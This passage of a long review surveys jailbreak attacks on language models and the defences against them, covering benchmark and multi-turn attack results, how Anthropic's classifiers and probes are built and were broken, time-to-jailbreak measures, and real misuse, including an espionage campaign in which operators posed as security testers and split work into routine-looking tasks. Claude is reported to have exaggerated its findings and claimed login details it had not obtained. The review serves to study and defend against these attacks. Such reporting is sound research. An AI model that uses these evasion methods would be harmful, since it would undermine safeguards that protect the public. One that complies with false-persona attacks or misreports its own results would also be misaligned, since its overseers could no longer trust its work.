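SelfReminder worked far better on Llama than on Mistral. Xu and colleagues suggest that Mistral's safety training is weaker, which is plausible because a reminder relies on safety behaviour that the model has already learned. Hidden State Guard was the most effective defence, cutting success by at least 96% for 11 of the 13 attacks. The exceptions were translation and ActorBreaker, which spreads a request over several turns. ActorBreaker was the hardest attack to stop, and no defence reduced its success by more than 65% on either model.

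The defences also differed in how much they slowed answers. Aligner added about 30 seconds per answer and sometimes spoiled correct ones. Hidden State Guard added about three seconds, and Circuit Breakers added almost no delay. Most of the defences had little effect on performance in mathematics and logic, but those tasks are poor tests of whether a filter blocks innocent questions about sensitive subjects.

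Hidden State Guard's results are provisional. Xu and colleagues say that defences based on internal states still need testing against attackers who know about them. This testing matters because Nasr and colleagues broke another defence, Circuit Breakers, on every request once they designed their attack for it.

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* tested 15 defences, separately and together, and found no single best choice. On Vicuna and GPT-3.5, the strongest single input filter reduced attack success by 79.9% on average, compared with 18.1% for a reminder in the prompt. A pipeline with two input filters, a reminder and three output filters reduced it by 97.4%, but added about two seconds per answer and lowered a standard measure of usefulness by 9.2%. Two small input filters alone reduced attack success by 86.7% with no measurable delay, though they lowered usefulness slightly more than the larger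 pipeline did.

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* then tried its three recommended combinations on two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with a different set of requests. Attack success fell by 85% to 100%. The larger combinations blocked 7% to 8% of harmless but borderline prompts, and the pair of small filters blocked 1.2%. The study chose its attacks for their success on undefended models, so these reductions, too, are weak evidence of how well the filters would work against an attacker who adapts to them.

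### Tests on the models of 2026

Franco used HackAgent, an open-source tool, to attack three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. Franco works at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, which develops HackAgent and so has some interest in showing that the tool finds problems. However, Franco used a strict standard, counting an apparent success only if at least four of five models from different companies classified the reply as harmful.

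| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion, one try | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Share of attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| TAP, counting only attempts with a reply | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, counting only attempts with a reply | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

The rates count one complete TAP search as one attempt, however many prompts it contained. About half of TAP's successes against the two Fable models came at the first step, so a longer search would probably have added little. Fixed disguises, such as encodings, ciphers and DAN-style role-play, did almost nothing. In about 47,000 attempts on each model, they succeeded 0.17% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. (Franco did not run them on Fable 5.1.)

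Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, had the highest overall attack success rate, and persuasion succeeded about 18 times as often on it as on Fable 5. Franco takes this as evidence that robustness can fall from one version to the next. But a newer attacker model wrote the prompts for Fable 5.1, and nobody has repeated the test on Fable 5 with that attacker. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised the rates for both attacks about equally. This isn't entirely convincing, because persuasion gets only one try and so depends more on how well the attacker writes. Still, a stronger attacker can't explain why TAP's success on requests concerning child safety fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1, so the model itself had evidently changed too, and improved in at least one respect.

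The ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 depends partly on how many of the five judges must agree that a jailbreak succeeded. If one is enough, Opus 4.8 has the highest jailbreak rate (10.39%, against 9.91% for Fable 5.1). If all five must agree, Fable 5.1's rate is three times that of Opus 4.8. Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule.

Franco also attributes much of Fable 5's advantage under TAP to empty replies, since the three models' rates are closer when these are left out. The adjusted rates should be compared with care, because an empty reply to a harmful request is a successful defence, and the requests that Fable 5 did answer probably differed in mixture from those that Opus 4.8 answered. The adjusted figures are better read as a warning that a developer can lower a model's attack success rate by making it answer less often, which also makes it less useful to people with legitimate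 questions.

Two recent attack papers report much higher success rates. *RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) allowed ten queries for each of 50 requests and used one DeepSeek model as the judge. It reported success on 100% of requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, 92% to Claude Sonnet 5 and 80% to Gemini 3.8 Flash. *For Research Purpose Only* (He and Li, 2026) used automated judges and five separate runs, and reported an average success rate of 80.7% on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

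These figures are hard to reconcile with Franco's, or with the pilot runs for *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, in which attacks on the leading commercial models scored close to zero. Judging explains some of the gap, because it is easier to satisfy one judge than four out of five. The models and requests also differ. But the age of the attacks probably matters most. Franco and *CASCADE* used methods that developers have had years to study, while the two attack papers introduced new ones. A low success rate for published attacks is weak evidence about new ones, as it was for the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. Inventors also have good reason to present their attacks favourably, so independent replications would be useful.

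*RedDarwin* includes a small test of how well AI agents attack without ready-made attacks. Two general-purpose coding agents received 20 requests, with ten queries allowed per request. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, they succeeded on 25% and 30% of the requests. These figures are rough because there were so few requests, but they suggest that an attacker no longer needs to know the research literature, or even choose a method, to have some success against a recent commercial model.

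### Cisco's tests of longer conversations

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study from Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems, compares single prompts with conversations in which the attacker can adapt. In May 2026, Conley and Chang tested 15 closed models from five companies, using 2,006 single prompts for each model and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. They tested the models without the system prompts and content filters that a finished product would have.

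Single prompts succeeded 2.19% to 64.91% of the time, depending on the model, and multi-turn attacks succeeded 7.89% to 88.30% of the time. With multi-turn attacks, the success rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5, from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4 and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro. The first two models would look about equally safe if tested only with single prompts. Cisco had earlier found a similar pattern in eight open-weight models. According to digit.fyi, multi-turn attacks on those models succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts, and their success rate reached 92.78% on Mistral Large-2.

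Conley and Chang conclude that single-turn rates are a poor guide to behaviour in conversation, and the large gaps support this conclusion. But the gaps do not show that the extra turns caused the whole difference. With the same requests and equally good prompts, a multi-turn attack should never do worse than a single prompt. Yet all three of Amazon's Nova models resisted the multi-turn attacks better than the single-turn ones, in one case by almost 35 percentage points. The two tests must therefore have differed in more than the number of turns, for instance in how difficult the requests were. The multi-turn sample is also effectively smaller than its 6,986 attacks, because they came from 1,456 conversations, or about 97 per model, and attacks within one conversation are unlikely to be independent.

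In July 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Cisco researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The headline gives a success rate of up to 88%, which matches the highest rate in Cisco's May report. If the figure comes from that report, it is not a rate for biological weapons specifically, because Cisco's tests covered many kinds of content. Its single prompts were most successful at obtaining hate speech, profanity and specialised advice.

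### Why some developers' models resist better

Attacks can succeed far more often on one model than on another of similar ability. In Cisco's test, multi-turn attacks succeeded more than six times as often on Gemini 3 Pro as on Claude Opus 4.5. Neither size nor age explains such differences. In the benchmark by Xu and colleagues, the average success rate was 41.6% for Llama 3 8B and 61.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which is more than 80 times larger. It was 35.1% for Qwen2.5-Max and 61.8% for Qwen3-235B, a later model from the same developer.

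Some of the gap may come from provider filters and restricted interfaces, which an open-weight model tested by itself doesn't have. Xu and colleagues list "guardrails" among the safety measures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o1-mini, so a filter, rather than the model's own training, may have stopped some attacks. LAA uses token probabilities to guide its search, and it may have failed on several closed models because their interfaces revealed less.

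The rest presumably comes from training and how much effort a developer puts into it. Xu and colleagues suggest three causes: extensive attacks by outside testers before release, several layers of safety training, and *deliberative alignment*, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason about its safety policy before it answers. Deliberative alignment should help because a model that first works out what a disguised task would produce has a chance to recognise the harm despite unfamiliar wording. The model also no longer has to decide whether to refuse in the first few tokens of its reply, where Qi and colleagues found that ordinary safety training is concentrated.

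The benchmark offers only modest support for this explanation. Of its ten models, o1-mini had the lowest average attack success rate and is the only one for which Xu and colleagues list deliberative alignment. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are listed without it, came within seven percentage points of o1-mini. ReNeLLM still succeeded on 68.5% of requests to o1-mini, so reasoning did not reliably reveal the purpose of the innocent-looking task.

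Cisco's results include something closer to a controlled comparison. Turning on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the success rate of multi-turn attacks by 44.83 percentage points in an otherwise identical test. This is the best evidence here that reasoning before answering can make a model harder to jailbreak, although Conley and Chang present their analysis as comparative, not causal. The result also does not show whether the model was reasoning about a safety policy or reading the conversation more carefully. A company that turns reasoning off to save time or money may lose much of the model's resistance to these attacks, and its users would have no way of knowing.

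## Expert testing of deployed systems with added classifiers

Cisco's tests, like many benchmarks, examined models without the content filters a finished product would have. But some companies now add classifiers to their strongest models to block help with weapons. Much of the evidence about such systems comes from red teaming, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission. Some red teamers work for government institutes, and others take part in bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the flaws they report.

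Unlike a benchmark's success rate, red teaming can show how much time and skill it takes to find a working jailbreak, and whether that jailbreak is universal, meaning that it works on most requests in a domain. Someone trying to make a chemical weapon would have many questions, so a jailbreak that worked on only one would be of little use.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, illustrate this with a simple calculation. Suppose a project has *N* steps, all of which must succeed, and a fully detailed answer from the model gives a 95% chance of completing a step. With an unguarded model, the chance of completing the project is 0.95^*N*. Now suppose that safeguards let through a fully detailed answer only 60% of the time and a half-detailed one otherwise, and that a half-detailed answer gives a 50% chance. The chance of completing the project becomes

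(0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5)^*N* = 0.77^*N*

The safeguards reduce the chance of success from 60% to 7% for a ten-step task, and from about 8% to about two in a million for a 50-step task. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the true reduction would be much smaller, because real people can notice that a step has failed and ask again. Still, the calculation shows why partial protection can matter a great deal when a task has many steps.

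Red teaming has its own weaknesses as evidence. A failed search shows only that these testers found no jailbreak with the time and rewards they had. Successful methods also tend to stay confidential, because publishing them would help attackers, so outsiders can rarely check or repeat a result. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a member of the UK AI Security Institute's red team describes the resulting confusion, in which social media posts make jailbreaking look very easy while some company papers make it look hard. Both impressions can be accurate, since a developer may block requests for weapon recipes far more strictly than requests for rude jokes.

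### Training classifiers from written rules

The best-documented example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules for what content the classifiers should allow and block. For instance, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with acquiring restricted chemicals.

A language model without refusal training then writes requests and answers in every category. The developers create more examples by translating these, rephrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also add harmless text so the classifiers learn what ordinary use looks like. If a new threat appears, the developers can change the rules and generate new examples, which is much faster than collecting and labelling real ones.

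When Sharma and colleagues left out the examples generated from rules about harmless content, the classifiers caught far fewer attacks at the same limit on false alarms.

One classifier checks the user's prompt. Another checks the model's answer while the model is still writing it, and stops the answer if the estimated harm crosses a threshold. The difficulty is that the training labels apply to whole answers, whereas this classifier has to judge unfinished ones. Its training therefore minimises

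*λ* × (error in predicting the next token) + Σₜ (error of *pₜ* as a prediction of *y*)

where *y* is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, and *pₜ* is the classifier's estimate after *t* tokens. The first term, with its weight *λ*, helps to preserve the classifier's general ability with language. As training proceeds, the developers gradually replace *pₜ* with the highest estimate so far. This matches how the system works in use, because it cannot take back a decision to stop an answer.

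### A bounty and a public challenge

Anthropic first tested a prototype through a bug bounty that offered up to $15,000. It invited 405 people, of whom 183 actively participated over two months, and asked them to find one method that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic's usual figure of "over 3,000 hours" reflects the low end of that interval. Even that may be somewhat high, because the researchers calibrated the estimate with participants' self-reported hours.

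A language model graded each answer against a checklist drawn from an unguarded model's answers to the same question. An answer passed if it scored at least half as well as the unguarded model's. None of the 113 reports had passing answers to all ten questions, although nine had passing answers to more than six. When the researchers required the full level of detail, no report had more than five passing answers.

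Participants tried many of the methods described in earlier sections, including role-play, gradual escalation and well-known templates such as DAN. None of the most successful reports used an established universal jailbreak. They mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading, such as high scores given to some answers largely because they were very long.

This result was impressive, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. That made it impractical to sell and probably made it harder to jailbreak. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was an error in the surrounding software, which sent up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues reasonably attribute this to the software and not to the classifier, though a real attacker could still have exploited it.

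In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a week, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web summary of the research, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge and held more than 300,000 conversations. Four participants got through all eight questions, none of them before the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close. It paid the four $55,000 in total.

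About 1% of the participants therefore succeeded, but the true share may be lower. All 339 had passed the first question, so the count probably leaves out people who never passed it.

Anthropic points out two ways in which the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants when an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated suspicious users and fixed weaknesses. However, a determined attacker could spend months, while the challenge lasted a week and Anthropic announced the prizes only on the third day.

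### What the classifiers add to safety training

Constitutional Classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. This is their best-known result, and it comes from an automated test of an improved version, not from the bounty. For the test, Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons, including some designed to get past classifiers.

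Sharma and colleagues had discarded prompts that failed even on a model without refusal training. The remaining prompts were unusually effective, so the 86% doesn't estimate how often jailbreaks usually work. The 4.4% is more informative because the researchers tested the classifiers on kinds of attack that they had kept out of the training data. But the prompts were fixed in advance, so the figure is weak evidence about attackers who adapt.

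Sharma and colleagues also took a random sample of prompts from the bounty and sent them to several versions of the system.

| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model without refusal training | About 16% |
| Model with ordinary safety training | About 14% |
| With an input classifier added | 2% |
| With input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

Even the model that never refused gave a sufficiently detailed answer only 16% of the time. The researchers suspect that participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the safeguards. On these prompts, safety training lowered the attack success rate by only about two percentage points, and the classifiers blocked almost all of the remaining successful attacks.

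### A cheaper system that reads both sides

In the original design, the input classifier read only the prompt and the output classifier read only the answer, so an attacker could try to make each look harmless by itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes further testing by Anthropic that found such attacks. Some of them made the model much less capable. One reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49%. The researchers did not find this reassuring, because the difference between the two suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy even less.

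They then built an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It was more robust but needed about 50% more computing power than the original pair. To reduce this, they checked exchanges in two stages. A classifier that needs little computing power screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because a flag leads only to a closer check, not to a refusal.

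In the final version, the first stage is a *linear probe*, which takes a weighted sum of the activations that the model has already computed while writing its answer:

*zₜ* = *W* · *ψₜ* + *b*

Here *ψₜ* is the list of activations at token *t*, and training sets the weights *W* and the constant *b*. A high *zₜ* indicates harmful content. The system averages the score over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

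If the averaged score crosses a threshold, a separate classifier reads the exchange and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe and the classifier work better together than either does alone because they tend to make different mistakes. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of it to the second stage.

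Cunningham and colleagues had red teamers attack each design, again with eight questions about weapons. The researchers counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever one method got the system to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
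| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8% |
| Probe, then both together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5% |

The saving in cost is large and beyond doubt. The gain in robustness is less certain, because it rests on so few discoveries. If the oldest and newest designs were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the newest would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. The three newer designs together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and by the same reasoning chance would produce such a good result only about 4% of the time. It is therefore fairly likely that reading both sides of the conversation helps, but the table can't establish which of the newer designs is the most robust. (The calculation also treats attempts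 as independent, which they are not when one person makes thousands of them.)

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. If discoveries arrive at random, that result is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with one discovery in every 580 hours of similar effort. The history of the two-stage design is a stronger reason for caution. Participants in its large, well-paid bounty also found no universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

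### Measuring safeguards by the time they take to break

The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, has tested more than 30 leading AI systems since late 2023. Its red team often works with the companies before and after a release, so it sees systems that most academic researchers do not. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) states that the team found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

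Every system fails, so a pass-or-fail record would show no progress. The institute therefore also reports how long an expert took to find a universal jailbreak.

| Comparison | Less protected | Better protected |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| The same model, other misuse and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| Open-weight and closed models | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

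The often-quoted 40-fold increase comes from comparing two models six months apart. The comparison shows that a company can make its model much harder to jailbreak, but it doesn't establish an industry-wide trend because it covers only two unnamed systems and one heavily guarded subject. The institute also found that two recent models from different providers differed about tenfold in how long they took to jailbreak for the same category of request.

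On the earlier model, the expert exploited a publicly known weakness, which worked on 98% of requests. The expert had to develop a new attack for the later model, and that attack worked on 89%. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack, and warns that a model's compliance does not show that a novice could use the answer.

Time to jailbreak is a useful measure because, unlike a success rate on fixed prompts, it reflects how much effort an attacker needs. But it varies with the tester's skill and luck, and it measures only the first discovery. Once somebody has published a working method, the next person may need only minutes. A model that took an expert seven hours to jailbreak could therefore quickly lose most of that protection, unless its developer notices and responds.

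*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), an independent test by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimate was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000.

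The $14,000 figure is a lower limit for the attacks that FAR.AI tried, and someone with a better method might spend less. Still, the gap between the models is too large to dismiss, and Gemini's result is consistent with its high attack success rates in several of the earlier tests. FAR.AI's proposed minimum standard for safeguards consists entirely of defences that other developers already use in their products, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. If so, the companies with weaker safeguards could close much of the gap without waiting for new research.

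The AI Security Institute likewise attributes the differences mainly to effort. It compared models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to attacks from the 2025 competition it ran with Gray Swan. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (*R*² = 0.097). Those attacks targeted agents, so the figure may not hold exactly for questions about weapons, but it suggests that developers can't rely on greater capability alone to make models safer.

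### Why bans, monitoring and patches matter

The AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026, reports that a fully automated attack beat both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The attack cost about $330 and took 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers, and cost about $210 and took 800,000 queries against OpenAI's. Almost anyone could afford that, so the main practical obstacle is the number of queries.

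The institute used accounts that were exempt from bans. A provider would probably close an ordinary account that kept setting off its classifiers. As an invented example, suppose half of 660,000 queries set off a classifier and the provider closes an account after 100 flags. The attacker would need 3,300 accounts, and opening that many would be conspicuous. The classifier then blocks individual exchanges, and its flags also show the provider who is trying to get past it.

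The institute therefore recommends that providers look for suspicious patterns across many interactions as well as judge each one separately. A provider that examined each exchange only on its own would see hundreds of thousands of seemingly unrelated failures, followed by a success that looked harmless.

The attack also required considerable expertise. The institute spent months developing it, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. The result is therefore little evidence of what a typical user could do, but it shows that these classifiers could be beaten. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since added defences against the attack.

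In *Safeguards in 2025+*, a member of the institute's red team argues that preventing jailbreaks forever will probably be too hard, and that finding and fixing them quickly is more realistic. Bug bounties help by giving people a reason to report a jailbreak rather than use or sell it. Anthropic raised the maximum reward to $25,000 for a later version of Constitutional Classifiers, which guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*).

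However, a provider can fix only the weaknesses it learns about, and a successful jailbreak may go undetected. None of these measures works for open-weight models running on someone else's computer. Their developer cannot ban users, monitor traffic or patch copies people have already downloaded, and anyone who runs the model can leave out the classifiers.

### False alarms and narrow coverage

The prototype's 44% refusal rate shows that a robustness figure means little without the false-alarm rate at the same setting. The improved version, which targeted chemical weapons, refused only 0.38 percentage points more of 5,000 sampled conversations than the unguarded model, a difference of about 19 conversations that was not statistically significant. It also needed 23.7% more computing power. A version covering the prototype's full range of weapons refused about 1.74% of traffic.

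A filter can wrongly block many chemistry questions and still have a low error rate across all traffic, because most people never ask about chemistry. Sharma and colleagues found that the chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly blocked 1.5% of chemistry questions from a general knowledge test but 26% of those from GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes, which suggests that the small ones were not good enough at chemistry. The linear probe in the later system had a similar weakness, flagging more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

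Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the 2026 system adds only about 1% to computing costs and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries, an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, the older design with separate classifiers refused 0.073% of real traffic, so the new system's rate is only about a third lower. The two intermediate designs refused less than the new system, at 0.038% and 0.036%. Most of the 87% drop must therefore come from something other than the new design, such as different thresholds or rules.

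Even a refusal rate of 0.05% can mean that most refusals are mistakes, because real attempts to build weapons are presumably very rare. In ten million exchanges, the system would refuse 5,000. If 100 of those exchanges were real attempts and the system caught them all, 98% of its refusals would still affect people with legitimate questions. That may be acceptable if it prevents a catastrophe, but it is also a good reason not to ban someone after a single flag.

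The same reasoning limits how far developers can extend this protection. Few people have a legitimate need for detailed instructions on producing a dangerous pathogen, so a strict filter on that subject inconveniences relatively few. Requests involving fraud, hacking or hateful writing are harder to separate from legitimate work. A security engineer may need to understand an attack to stop it, and a novelist may need to write a convincing swindler.

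Companies have concentrated their defenses on the most dangerous subjects, so protection varies by subject. Sharma and colleagues note that their chemical-weapons classifiers were not meant to stop someone from planning a bank robbery. In the AI Security Institute's tests, one model resisted an expert's jailbreak attempts for five hours on biological misuse but for only ten minutes on another kind of request. The institute also found that, even within a protected category, some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

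## Jailbreaks in real use and the Fable 5 case

Studies of authorized red teaming often count failed attacks as well as successful ones. Researchers know much less about people who jailbreak models for their own purposes. The evidence consists mainly of prompts posted online, public collections of chats, and developers' accounts of the misuse they have detected.

### Prompts that people share

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and websites, and in open datasets. They identified 1,405 of these (9.3%) as jailbreaks, mostly from the tags users had given them. Three people then labelled a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

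Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 did so only once. Another 28 kept working on their prompts for more than 100 days and produced nine each on average. These 28 made up 3.5% of the accounts but supplied about 18% of the collection. Jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, one and a half times the length of an ordinary prompt, and often combined several techniques.

Shen and colleagues tested the prompts on six models, using questions from 13 categories that OpenAI's policy prohibited. Five prompts succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days. Across the six models, success rates were highest for political lobbying (85.5%), legal opinions (79.4%) and pornography (76.1%). A legal opinion from a chatbot may break its provider's policy but is hardly dangerous, so these rates are weak evidence of serious harm.

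After OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT on 6 November 2023, about 71% of the prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time. But changing a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. The new version had apparently become good at detecting popular prompts, but not slightly reworded versions of them.

*Don't Listen To Me* (2024) analyses another 448 jailbreak prompts, but many came from the same sites, so they are not a fully independent sample. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) uses votes from one of these sites, Jailbreak Chat, to estimate how the popularity of prompts changed during 2023, and finds that new prompts repeatedly displaced older ones. The votes only show which prompts people liked, so to estimate which ones they used, the researchers had to assume how novices and experienced users would choose.

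Conversation logs are closer to real use. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) combines several public collections, some of which include chats from jailbreaking communities. The researchers read a sample and found that most of the conversations were not jailbreak attempts but other uses, such as asking general-knowledge questions or finding out what the system could do. The jailbreak attempts were about as complex as normal conversations, which is a problem for any filter that looks for unusually elaborate prompts.

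That study's labels are crude, though. It counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if an automated measure rated both the user's and the model's text as toxic. This method would miss a polite request for a poison recipe that the model politely answered, and it would count a user who swore at the model and got a rude joke back. The study therefore can't show how often people obtain dangerous help.

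### An espionage campaign that used Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case of serious misuse. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into computer systems. Anthropic says the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

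Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the operators claimed to be employees of legitimate security firms doing defensive tests. Their software also divided the operation into small tasks that each looked routine. The false claim of employment is a persona prompt that describes an invented user, and dividing the operation into routine-looking tasks is a form of semantic steering.

This story is hard to defend against because it is true of many other users. Security firms do attack their clients' systems with permission, and a model that receives only text has no reliable way to check who is asking. Claiming a false job may also work better than the claims of good character that Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried without success on Llama 2, because a job explains why the user needs this particular help.

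The scale of the operators' activity, which peaked at several operations per second, exposed them. Anthropic then spent ten days investigating, banned the accounts as it found them and notified the affected organisations. Their detection illustrates why the AI Security Institute recommends looking for patterns across many interactions.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the major steps. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. This made the campaign less efficient, but the errors were not clearly a result of the safeguards, since models also invent results on legitimate tasks.

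"A handful out of 30" does not measure the jailbreak's success rate, because an intrusion can fail against good defences even if the model has complied with every request.

The method has since spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports the same way of working among every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. The company selected these cases because they were notable or new, and warns that they are not typical. The attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only case involving Fable or Mythos models was illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on a model's outputs. This is mildly encouraging, but Fable 5 was publicly available for only about nine weeks of the period.

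### How often attempts fail

Case reports begin with misuse that somebody noticed, so they cannot show how often attackers try and fail. Roughly,

reported cases = attempts × share that succeed × share of successes that someone detects and reports

Only the left-hand side is public. With invented numbers, very different situations produce the same ten reports.

| Attempts | Share that succeed | Share of successes reported | Reported cases |
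|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 10% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 10 |
| 100,000 | 1% | 1% | 10 |

Larger collections of cases have the same problem. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds of them had used AI for offensive tooling such as malware, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary of the findings by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. That figure leaves out attackers who Anthropic didn't detect or who used another company's model, and it doesn't show how many users asked for malware, got a refusal and gave up.

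*Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analyses roughly 1,360 adversarial dialogues from an organised challenge in which participants tried to jailbreak a model. A category that the study calls data poisoning succeeded most often, at 17.2%, while encoding and obfuscation succeeded least often, at 9.4%. About half of the dialogues used impersonation or fiction, although this was not the most successful approach. Some participants completed their tasks by simply asking.

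These percentages don't apply to criminals, who may have more time, more skill or a list of prompts that already work. But they show how a collection of successes can mislead, since someone who saw only the successful dialogues wouldn't know that most attempts had failed.

### The launch and recall of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. At launch, only a small number of trusted partners could use Mythos 5, for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was the public version. If its classifiers blocked a request on a sensitive subject, the less capable Opus 4.8 answered instead.

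Before the launch, the US government, the AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic warned at launch that it expected narrower jailbreaks and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

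Shortly after the release, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed the restrictions and published screenshots as evidence. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. The company argued that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also distinguished the model's own refusals, which users can sometimes overcome in nearly any model, from the separate classifiers that guard against the worst risks.

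Part of this dispute is about the word "jailbreak". Most researchers use it for anything that makes a model produce what it would normally refuse. Fable 5 can be jailbroken in that sense, since Franco's later tests with HackAgent got harmful replies from it in about 5% of TAP searches. Anthropic reserved the word for bypassing the core safeguards and getting meaningful help with something highly dangerous. Both are reasonable things to measure, but a company that uses the narrower definition can truthfully deny a jailbreak that a researcher has truthfully reported under the broader one. Whether the screenshots met even the broader definition depends on which model wrote the text in them, and the public has only the two parties' claims about that.

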